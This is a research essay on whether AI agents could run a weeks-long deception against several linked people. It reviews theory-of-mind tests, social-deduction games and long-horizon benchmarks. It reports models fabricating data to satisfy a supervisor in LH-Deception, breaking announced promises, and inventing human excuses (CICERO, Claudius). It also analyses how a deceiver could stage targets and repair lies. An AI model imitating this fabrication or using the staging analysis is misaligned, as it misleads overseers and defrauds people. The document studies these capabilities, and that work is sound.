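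Keeping a written record of what every other agent knew, wanted and thought raised GPT-4o's score from 0.15 to 0.40. A record of the same size about the agent's own plans raised it only to 0.33, so modelling the others helped. But a record of Ana's beliefs soon goes out of date if the agent never asks her anything. For example, if it doesn't ask whether she has spoken to Ben, it has to wait for her to mention it.

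A deceiver that runs several copies of itself also has to predict what the copies will do. Chen and colleagues suggest that identical models might coordinate in this way, but *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports this. In its experiments, agents running on the same model chose targets without exchanging messages. They correctly predicted each other's choices more than 90% of the time when they had to pick the same target. Accuracy fell to about 30% when they had to pick different ones, because identical agents tend to change their minds in the same way at the same time.

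### A model of minds, or learned patterns?

Researchers disagree about what a correct answer shows. The model may represent Ana's own view of the world and predict her actions from it, or it may only have learned from many texts that people look for things where they last saw them. Moore and colleagues call these causal and associative theory of mind, and argue that o3 has the associative kind. They admit that o3 could also have failed against the program because of poor planning or memory, or because the program shared unusually little information.

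One way to test whether a model tracks beliefs or only recalls familiar stories is to change those stories slightly. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Ullman altered false-belief stories so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by making a bag transparent. Models that had passed the original tests then failed. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories with seven kinds of alteration, in case models had seen Ullman's in training. With reasoning switched on, Claude was right every time on five of the seven kinds. Without reasoning, it made several mistakes. For example, in a story where Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes.

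Nearly every model failed the other two kinds. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude treated this as a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although anyone picturing the room would expect him to see the flower when he came in. De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to the models' difficulty in picturing a scene, and *Understanding Large Language Models* similarly traces many such errors to a weak grasp of the physical world, not of beliefs. These errors would still be a problem for a deceiver, because an agent that overlooks the notice beside Ana's desk about Thursday's meeting will misjudge what she knows.

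Studies of what happens inside models are evidence against the idea that they only repeat memorised answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers could separately read a character's belief and the true state of the world from the internal activity of two small models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives evidence for a mechanism that links each character to an object and its state, and retrieves the link when a question needs it. You et al. found that correct answers from two open models depended heavily on the one paragraph that settled the question. When the models got a higher-order question wrong, such as what Ana thinks Ben thinks, they had often used the evidence for a simpler one, such as what Ben thinks. These studies show the models keeping track of who believes what, but they don't prove that a model understands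 why Ana would act on her belief.

If an agent correctly predicts that Ana will text Ben, it makes no difference to her whether it used a model of her mind or a learned pattern. The risk depends on whether its predictions stay accurate in unfamiliar situations. Learned patterns may be enough for a romance-baiting scam, which puts many victims through a similar sequence of events and drops those who don't respond as expected. The manager's three targets could surprise her in ways that few stories describe, and results on the altered stories suggest that models are less reliable in such cases. Slater and colleagues also found that moving the same puzzles from a hotel to a wedding or a military base changed the models' success rates on false beliefs more than it changed people's, except for the weakest models, which almost always failed.

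### Many real people over weeks

None of these experiments required tracking the beliefs of many real people for weeks. Moore and colleagues used real people, but each persuader had a short conversation with one target at a time. The scenarios with several parties used at most five simulated colleagues each. Yang and colleagues, who tested memory in group chats, say that how memory works among several people remains largely unmeasured.

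The effect of time is also poorly tested. Saxena and colleagues tested three small models on DynToM, a set of questions about how characters' mental states change from scene to scene. The models scored between 13% and 36% on its multiple-choice questions, and the best score with any kind of help was 40%. Larger models might do much better, but the test covers only a few written scenes, which is much less than a month of Ana's life.

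Real beliefs are also less definite than those in the tests. Characters in the stories by You and colleagues either believe something or don't, and the researchers leave uncertainty and degrees of trust for later work. Ana might half believe that the meeting is cancelled, forget who told her, or mention it to Ben only because the late notice annoyed her.

To test this properly, researchers would have to ask each target every week what they believed and what they thought the others believed, then compare the answers with the agent's record. People would need to attempt the same task, since nobody has measured how well human deceivers do it either. MI5 could check its picture of what the Germans believed against intercepted German messages, but an agent without such messages might not learn that its record of Ana's beliefs was wrong until after she had texted Ben.

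## Can AI agents hold a cover story when targets question them and talk to each other?

An agent that correctly guessed what the official believed would still have to answer his questions. Suppose it poses as a brisk property agent with fifteen years in the trade. Even if the official never talks to another target, the agent may contradict itself, for example by saying that the lease starts in May and later that it starts in June. The persona may also change a little with each message, until the brisk property agent is writing long, patient replies and offering to help with anything else. This is called *persona drift*.

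A model plays a persona only because of the text in its context window. The instructions describing the property agent come at the start. As the conversation grows, they make up a smaller share of that text, and the replies depend more on recent messages and on the assistant habits the model learned in training. A stored record can supply the right lease date, but it does less to keep the persona's tone.

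The memory and privacy tests suggest that agents can get worse at following an early instruction as an interaction goes on. Wang and colleagues' agents with only private memory stores followed fewer of a user's early preferences in later rounds, and Claude Sonnet 5 guarded secrets less well the longer the questioning lasted. None of these agents was playing a persona, but all had to keep following something they had read much earlier. Human liars also contradict themselves under repeated questioning, so a few slips wouldn't make an agent worse than a person at keeping up a cover story.

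### One supervisor and fourteen linked tasks

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how false statements build up over a long project. A "performer" agent worked through 14 tasks for a start-up, from user research to a launch plan, with each task building on earlier ones. A "supervisor" agent commented on each attempt and allowed up to three per task. Each task also had a 50% chance of a disruptive event, such as the loss of survey data or a threat by investors to withdraw. The performer had no particular lie to defend, but inventing a figure was often the easiest way to satisfy the supervisor.

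After every attempt, the supervisor (GPT-5-mini) rated its trust in the performer from −1 to 1. When the project ended, an auditor (GPT-5) read the whole history and marked each exchange in which the performer had invented, concealed or evaded something. The auditor's verdicts agreed well with those of three human experts on a sample of 155 exchanges. The table gives averages over 20 runs per model.

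| Performer | Exchanges with deception | Supervisor's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4 | 30% | 0.25 |
| o4-mini | 31% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 34% | −0.21 |
| o3 | 41% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | −0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65% | −0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79% | −0.90 |

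Models that deceived more generally earned less trust, partly because the supervisor's instructions were to lower its trust when it noticed deception. But o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and still earned more trust, and gpt-oss-120b kept far more trust than GPT-4o. Some models' false statements therefore reduced the supervisor's trust less, either because the supervisor missed them or because it judged the rest of the work favorably.

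The models often added to their deception when challenged. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify its sources properly. The model replied that it had "internalized the requirements" but kept citing sources incorrectly. Xu and colleagues call such sequences chains of deception, in which a small departure from the rules leads to fabrication within a few exchanges.

These chains are easier to see in the full record. For four of the models, the researchers also had an auditor judge each step in isolation. It found deception in 43% of exchanges on average, compared with 50% when it could read the whole history. Masip and colleagues' readers had a similar advantage when they compared two interviews, and an official who scrolled back through his messages would have it too.

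Much of this deception substituted for competent work. Models that needed more attempts to satisfy the supervisor also deceived more often, and the auditor counted it as deception when a performer presented outside data as the company's own. Keeping up a planned cover story is a different task, and a model that invents figures under pressure may be good or bad at it. The performer also had only one target, a language model that had no one to compare accounts with.

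### Breaking promises in front of everyone

A group of listeners can check a speaker's words against what each of them sees. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six simple games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then acted. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6.

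In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five agents each choose a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill equally. They all do better if everyone chooses cheap meals than if everyone chooses expensive ones. But each agent gains by ordering an expensive meal, because the others pay most of its cost, so it has a reason to promise a cheap order and then break the promise.

When all five agents used the same model, the rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude in a game about shared effort to 98.6% for Llama in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Every model was fairly honest in some games and broke most of its announcements in others. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agents had planned more than 90% of them in private. GPT-5.2 was an exception in a game where one player must make a sacrifice to save the group, with only 4.5% planned. The models wrote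 these plans on request, so the plans may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

Agents can break their announcements without exploiting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents usually announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which left all five better off. GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, breaking 97% of their announcements, and earned no more than if they had all openly ordered the expensive meal. Their trust in one another stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

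All the players saw every announcement and action, so a false promise was exposed within the round. The experiment shows that models will keep breaking promises after the others have caught them, not that they can hide their deception. Claude was an exception in the Diner's Dilemma, where it broke all its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, after being caught.

Seeing evidence of deception didn't protect every target either. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 per round on average and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama seems to have treated their announcements as commitments, and the gap lasted all ten rounds even though Llama saw what they ordered each time. A deceiver could remain credible to such a target despite repeated contradictions, much as MI5's agents did after failed predictions.

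Models may also misstate their intentions without permission to lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents announce planned attacks to their neighbours in a game about shared resources. Some announcements were false even when the instructions didn't allow lying. Permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and had little effect on direct betrayal. As in Shi and colleagues' games, the other agents could soon compare an announcement with what the agent then did.

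### Hidden roles

In a *hidden-role game*, some players must conceal their role from others who can talk to each other. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves and know who the other wolves are. At night they choose a villager to kill. By day all the survivors discuss who the wolves might be and vote to remove someone. Some villagers have special powers. The seer, for example, can learn one player's role each night. Mafia has nearly the same rules.

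These games are the closest laboratory case to a group of targets who compare what they've been told. A wolf must claim to be a villager, answer questions in front of everyone, and vote consistently with what it says. But it tells everyone the same story during the day, so unlike the manager, it doesn't have to keep track of separate stories. The villagers also know somebody is lying, which makes them more suspicious than most real targets.

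Deceivers often win when language models play all the roles. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana et al., 2025) reports that wolves won 70 of 100 games and villagers won 10, with no winner in the rest. Players correctly judged whether another player's statement was deceptive only 52% of the time. The doctor, an honest role, attracted more suspicion than the wolves. These figures may rest on far fewer than 100 games, because the paper's role-by-role results cover only 324 statements, about as many as ten games would produce at its reported average.

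*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found a similar advantage in Among Us, a game where secret impostors try to kill a crew before it finishes its tasks. Agents running on Llama 3.2 won more often as impostors than as crew, and the gap was larger when there were more impostors.

Deceivers' high win rates can come from a game's rules as much as from their skill at lying. In Avalon, players choose teams for a series of missions, and members of a secret evil team can sabotage the missions they join. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that the good side has the harder task because it must infer who is evil from votes and failed missions, while the evil players know one another from the start. Comparing different deceivers under the same rules is therefore more informative than counting how often deceivers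 win.

The French start-up Foaster had seven models play Werewolf against each other, with ten matches per pair. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 matches (96.7%), counting those it played as wolf and as villager. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, GPT-5 was also the strongest wolf and could control the discussion over several days. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 could sway a vote but rarely kept up the deception into the second day. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led a separate Werewolf ranking that Kelly (2026) describes in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, but the announcement doesn't give separate results for deceiving and detecting.

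### Compared with people

In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) had 64 people play 21 games of Mafia by text, each with one AI player. The AI used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, and won about as often as people did, whether or not it was in the mafia. But only about two of every eight players were mafia, so the AI probably had to deceive others in only about five games, and whether it won also depended on its teammates.

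The people knew that one player was an AI, and 59.6% of their guesses identified it, compared with about 15% expected from random guessing. They were therefore much better than chance at spotting it, although Eckhaus and colleagues present the result as a sign that it blended in. The AI's messages averaged 11 words, compared with 4 for human players, and it repeated itself more. It played a harmless villager well enough to win but failed to pass as a person, and an AI running a romance-baiting scam would have to both play a false role and pass as a person.

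*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 Mafia games among GPT-4o agents with 28 among people. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day and tried to name the two mafia members. The table shows how often it got at least one right.

| Transcript up to | AI games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
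| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived better than people did. The evidence is weak, because the gap is small on most days and reverses on the fourth, when only nine AI games and eight human ones remained. The games also differed greatly in style, with messages averaging 110 words among the AI players and 6 among people. There is clearer evidence that the mafia became easier to find as the AI players said and did more, and by the third day the detector was well above chance. A deceiver who has to keep talking for weeks would give its targets far more material.

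In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues tested human and AI deceivers against the same kinds of AI opponent in Avalon. The opponents were o4-mini and GRAIL, which combined a language model with a program that calculated from votes and mission results how likely each player was to be evil. The table shows how often the evil team won, calculated from the reported win rates for the good side.

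| Evil team | Against o4-mini | Against GRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon, a method that prompts GPT-4.1 several times per turn | 95% | 55% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 50% | 10% |
| Two human novices | 73% | 33% |

Rahimirad and colleagues judge people to be better deceivers than the AI agents, because GRAIL was less certain which of the human players were evil. But the win rates don't clearly show that the human players, who were novices, were better than AI systems from early 2025. People won about as often as DeepSeek R1 and less often than ReCon. The comparison is rough, since each win rate comes from 15 or 20 games, and in the human games one of the four good players was also a person.

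The opponent affected the results as much as the deceiver did. Every evil team did far worse against GRAIL, which kept an exact record of who had been on which failed mission. Plain language models sometimes missed simple deductions from that record. Targets who keep careful notes, or use software to do so, may therefore be much harder to deceive than those who rely on their impression of a conversation.

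### What gave the deceivers away

The most revealing mistakes were statements only a wolf could have made. In one of Foaster's games, a wolf running on Kimi-K2 tried to sound analytical by asking why the wolves had attacked Alice, though nobody had announced the target. When Alice asked how it knew, the wolf claimed to be the witch, a villager who would have had that information. The claim held off the others for a while, but the real witch eventually killed the wolf with a potion.

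The agent had its secret knowledge and the public discussion in the same context window and had to write as though it had seen only the discussion. A deceiver with several targets has to do this for each of them. If the official tells the agent when the training centre opens and the agent mentions the date to the investor, it reveals that it knows something the investor never told it.

Other wolves gave themselves away by agreeing too closely. In another game, two wolves running on Grok 4 defended each other so promptly that the villagers noticed, voted one out and poisoned the other. Masterman had warned that MI5's agents would look suspicious if their reports were too similar. An AI deceiver running several personas on one model is particularly likely to have this problem, since identical copies tend to reason and write alike.

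Some wolves survived apparently decisive evidence. When a seer correctly accused another Grok 4 wolf, the wolf claimed to be the real seer and accused her in return, and the last undecided villager believed it. A wolf running on Grok 4 Fast got the village to vote out a seer by calling her accusation rushed and divisive. Such bluffs tended to fail against groups that insisted on evidence. Foaster chose its examples for interest, so they don't show how common these mistakes are.

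The best source for frequencies is *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5,404 public statements by 12 models in Chinese Werewolf games. It compared wolves with villagers, leaving out special roles. Wolves used more words expressing certainty and more expressing doubt. Human raters who didn't know the roles scored wolves about 0.4 points higher than villagers, on a four-step scale, for explaining and defending themselves more than the situation called for.

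Five language models then tried to tell from one statement whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager. After seeing two labelled wolf statements and two labelled villager statements from the same speaker model, they were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single message is therefore a weak clue, but a long conversation contains many messages. Cui and colleagues didn't check which statements were false. They also had no human games for comparison, so people who play wolves may reveal themselves in the same way.

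Agents also failed because they misjudged other players. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) added a Jester, who wins by getting voted out. GPT-4.1 wolves treated the Jester as an ordinary villager, even though they would lose if it was voted out. This resembles the weakness in belief-tracking tests, where models often got a fact about someone right but didn't use it.

Players with a memory of past games can learn a deceiver's habits. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon in a row and keep notes on one another. The agents described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after he had played a good role and never after he had played an evil one. They wrote these notes after learning everyone's role, so the notes don't show that they could have recognised an evil Bob during play.

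A good reputation might also help a deceiver. Over the last 30 games, the two best-regarded agents got 46% more places on missions than the two worst-regarded, though Ellawela doesn't give separate figures for the games in which they were evil. Evil agents were also more patient when they had more time to reason, letting early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games, compared with 27 of 76 games with little reasoning. The sample is small, but it suggests that how much an agent reasons can change how it deceives.

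### CICERO and the dispute over its honesty

Diplomacy is closer to the manager's situation than Werewolf is, because any two players can talk in private, whereas Werewolf players mostly speak in public. Each of Diplomacy's seven players controls a European power in the years before the First World War and bargains with the others before everyone moves at once. A player who promises help to two enemies risks that they will compare messages.

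Meta's CICERO played 40 online games of Diplomacy against people in 2022 and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. One part of the program planned the moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. This probably kept its messages more consistent than a language model alone could have at the time.

Meta said it had trained CICERO to be largely honest and helpful to the people it talked to. CICERO's messages were supposed to describe moves it intended to make, though it could change its plan later. Critics, including Peter Park and colleagues in a 2024 survey of AI deception, argued that the game records contradicted this. They pointed out that CICERO had promised England support while arranging an attack with Germany. They also cited a time when CICERO went offline for several minutes and, when asked where it had been, replied that it had been on the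 phone with its girlfriend.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If deception requires an intention to cause a false belief, then calling CICERO deceptive requires evidence that its planner aimed to cause one. Chen and colleagues define deception only by its effects, so England's mistaken trust and CICERO's likely gain are enough. The reply about the girlfriend shows how readily a language model can invent a human excuse, even in a system whose makers wanted it to be honest. Neither example shows that CICERO could maintain incompatible stories with several people who compared them.

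### A lasting weakness or old evidence?

These failures may mean that language models are poor at acting as though they don't know something. Kimi-K2's question about Alice fits this explanation, and so do Ruzzetti and colleagues' privacy tests, in which strong models revealed a secret after correctly answering that the group shouldn't hear it. Cui and colleagues also found some evidence for it when they gave six models the same public discussion and made them either villagers speaking normally or wolves told to speak as villagers. As wolves, the models used slightly more words expressing certainty and strong emotion. The wolves also had different instructions, so hidden knowledge may not have caused the change. If it did, better storage wouldn't remove the problem.

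The failures may instead reflect older models, honesty training or too little effort to bring out the ability. Age explains a good deal. Kao and colleagues used GPT-4o, and Eckhaus and colleagues used a model with only 8 billion parameters. None of the experiments included GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, which You and colleagues tested on beliefs. The gap between GPT-5 and the weaker models in Foaster's games suggests that models got better at sustained deception as their general ability improved.

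Honesty training is a weaker explanation, at least for the games. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) used a game of hidden Liberals and Fascists. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the Fascist leader, reasoned that it could safely claim to be a Liberal because nobody could verify it. Models seem willing to lie when the rules of a game call for it. Training may matter more outside games. In Xu and colleagues' project, GPT-4o deceived in 65% of exchanges under high pressure but 51% under the most extreme pressure, when it often responded with a statement about staying honest and reliable. A low rate of deception in such a test may reflect reluctance, so it can't show that a model would be bad at deceiving if it tried.

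ReCon provides the strongest evidence that tests have underestimated this ability. Its agent used GPT-4.1, which has no built-in extended reasoning, yet it beat o4-mini, which has it, as a deceiver. How the researchers organised the agent's thinking apparently mattered more than the choice between these two models. Ellawela's more patient evil agents also suggest that a short, cheap test can miss some of what a model can do. Most of the experiments gave the deceiver its role, the rules and a transcript, but nothing like the Twenty Committee's weekly check of what each double agent could safely reveal.

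The obvious mistakes probably reflect the models and set-ups of 2025 more than a permanent limit. It is less clear whether the subtler signs will disappear, because detectors are improving too. GRAIL cut every team's success sharply by doing little more than tracking votes and missions. In a real deception, the outcome may depend on whether the targets have any reason to look that closely, and the official had none before the dinner.

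The game Diplomacy would be a better test than more rounds of Werewolf. Researchers could give a current model different stories to tell six people, let those people talk privately, and have human players try the same task. They could record how often two people compared conflicting accounts, how often they recognised the conflict, and whether the deceiver could explain it to both without creating a new one.

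## Can AI agents plan and steer a deception for weeks?

Deceiving many people takes planning as well as memory and consistency. The deceiver has to choose whom to approach, when, and what to prepare for. One who plans well will rarely have to explain two conflicting stories to people who have already compared them.

Suppose an AI agent takes over the manager's scheme and needs three signatures within six weeks. If it tells all three targets their stories on the first day, each of the three pairs has six weeks in which it could discover a conflict, or 18 pair-weeks of risk. If it approaches one target at the start, another after two weeks and the last after four, the pairs are at risk for four, two and two weeks, or 8 pair-weeks. But if the last target refuses, the agent has only two weeks to find a replacement. The first target also has the longest time to notice that nothing is happening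 in the building.

The agent must also prepare its excuse for the day in April when no training centre opens, because the official is more likely to accept a delay if the agent mentioned the possibility in February. Software can easily remind the agent of a date, but the agent has to recognise in February that April will be a problem.

Signs of suspicion are ambiguous. If the official takes three days to reply and then asks for the plans, he may doubt the story, or his office may ask for plans with every lease. Anxious reassurance could make him suspicious if he wasn't already. But a careless reply could send him to the investor for answers. Asking him a question might help, but models often ask too little, as o3 did in Moore and colleagues' experiment.

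Repairing a lie is harder still with several targets. If the official hears about the furniture, the agent might tell him it will be gone before the trainees arrive in April. That could satisfy him, but the colleague has heard that the office repairs will last until summer. The agent would then have to change the story it told her too, or find a different explanation for him. Sometimes it would do better to follow Masterman's advice and do nothing it can't undo, since the official may forget about the furniture.

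### How small errors add up, and how repairs help

If an agent gets each step (a message or decision) right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99% reliability the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and at 99.99% it is about 90%. Even at 99.99%, the agent with 1,000 targets would have less than a 1% chance of sending its 50,000 replies without a mistake.

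This makes long deceptions look harder than they are, because most errors needn't be fatal. The target may overlook a mistake, or the agent may correct it in time. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and let s be the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do any damage. The chance of surviving n steps is then

(1 − ε(1−s))ⁿ.

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each of 1,000 steps, its deception has a 37% chance of surviving when it repairs none of its errors, 61% when it repairs half, and 90% when it repairs nine in ten.

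Linked targets make s smaller. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its errors, and each repair has a 1% chance of clashing with what each of the other targets has been told. With two other targets, 98% of repairs clash with no one's story, and the agent survives 1,000 steps 89% of the time. With 49 others, only 61% of repairs avoid a clash, and survival falls to 64%. These figures are illustrative, but they show that an equally careful agent could do worse with a larger group.

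A model's mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". The researchers read failed runs on three tests of agents and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct was subjective. An agent that wrongly told the official the lease starts in June might then invent a June opening ceremony, much as the agents in Xu and colleagues' start-up project moved from small departures to fabrication.

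*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law. Long runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. This would do more harm in the manager's scheme than in a fraud against strangers, since one ruined conversation could ruin the other two.

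Many failures start with an inaccurate record of the work. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), agents often lose track of what they must achieve, what they have done and what they have learned. The paper proposes an independent check on each change to that record. MI5 had a similar safeguard, requiring someone to approve every message. But a program can check whether a file exists far more easily than whether the official still believes in the training centre.

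### How long a task can models complete?

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert takes rather than how long the model takes. METR times skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length where that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length where it is 80%.

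In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to better reliability and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. The pace has since quickened to a doubling about every four months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

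| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 50% horizon roughly doubled between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon hardly changed. The intervals are too wide to draw a firm conclusion from this, though the 80% horizon would matter more to a deceiver who must not fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at about four hours.

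METR has since tried harder tasks, including much longer ones and some that depend on judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about how well public models can contribute to AI research, and warn that this is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but the models designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

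A 12-hour time horizon doesn't limit a model to deceptions that last 12 hours. The manager's scheme lasted a month, but writing her messages might have taken a few hours in all. The scheme was hard because the messages depended on one another and on events in between. METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. Defrauding a thousand strangers is closer to that, but a plot among acquaintances is more like METR's example of a long task, debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

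### Why success at software may not carry over to people

A programmer can run a program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, or restore the earlier version if the change makes things worse. The official doesn't tell the agent when he stops believing in the training centre. The agent also can't undo a mistake, because the official remembers the first explanation when he hears the second.

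METR has acknowledged much of this. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, a program scores every answer, no other agents are involved, and very few tasks penalize mistakes. Witkin goes too far in concluding that the measure reveals almost nothing about real work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, although it solved only four reliably. Agents have also built a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take people weeks or months, but these projects were unusually well specified. Getting the official to sign is also a clear goal, but an agent pursuing it gets much less information along the way about whether it is getting closer.

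In AI companies' records of their own work, agents' success varies widely from job to job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks that would take four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

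Naam estimates that agents reached 80% success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's figure is four hours, but part of the gap comes from how the two measure time. METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster, so work that takes an insider 16 minutes could take a METR tester nearly three hours. The rest of the gap may come from the messiness of real work. The tasks at OpenAI and Google are still mainly technical, so they show how agents cope with messier work but not how they deal with people.

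People may be easier for an agent to deal with than software in one respect. A single wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas the official might accept any of a hundred replies to the same question. He may also help the agent by suggesting an explanation himself, as the unsuspecting interviewers did in the experiment Burgoon described. An agent could therefore write acceptable messages more reliably than it writes working code. The larger problem is that the agent may not learn which message was unacceptable until weeks later.

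### Running a shop for a year

Business simulations resemble this problem more closely, because their agents deal with suppliers and wait for the results of old decisions. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had an agent run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, tracking it and setting prices. It tested whether the agent could keep doing these simple jobs sensibly for a long time. Some runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made more money than the human baseline, but the results varied more than a person's would have.

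Every model had runs that collapsed. The Decoder describes a typical one, in which the agent wrongly believes an order has arrived, then gets stuck in a loop or gives up. Other agents forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. They rarely recovered. This happened whatever the size of the context window, so a lack of room for the history doesn't fully explain the failures. The agents acted on false beliefs about their own situation, which would be especially dangerous for a deceiver who must keep the truth separate from several invented versions of it.

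The successor, Vending-Bench 2, is harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says that the agent runs its business for a simulated year and that its score is an average over five runs. Some suppliers are now adversarial, and deliveries can arrive late or fail. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary, says that an agent starts with $500 and exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages in each run. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026, finished with more than $7,000. They still had weaknesses in negotiating, vetting suppliers and keeping to a strategy.

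The two versions have different rules, so we can't compare the amounts of money. But the newer agents make the kinds of mistakes a mediocre shopkeeper would, while the older ones sometimes stopped running the shop. The length of the runs also suggests that agents can recover from mistakes. An agent that got 99.9% of its messages right would make about three to six errors in a run, and would finish without any at most 5% of the time. Agents that regularly end the year with a profit are therefore either much more reliable than that or able to recover from their errors.

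The final balance is weak evidence of whether an agent was honest, because an agent that invents a rival offer to get a lower price scores as well as one that gets the same price by ordering in bulk. Only by reading the messages could one tell whether a high score came from skilful deception of suppliers.

In *MerchantBench* (2026), the best combination of language model and agent framework ran an online shop for 365 simulated days and ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. The test covered eight models, each under two frameworks, in 48 runs. The simulation used 98,843 real product records and gave the agents 26 tools. Agents learned of supplier problems promptly but learned how customers' orders had turned out only after a delay, so they had to track individual orders and revisit earlier decisions.

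The manager faces a similar delay. The official's signature in February looks like a success, but the problems caused by an unwise promise appear in April. An agent that judges its plan by how people respond today will keep making such promises. *MerchantBench* doesn't isolate this weakness, though, since an agent could also fall behind by pricing poorly or choosing the wrong products.

### Agents with real customers

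Real people do things the designers of a simulation don't expect. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It found suppliers for unusual requests, but it lost money, and mischievous employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

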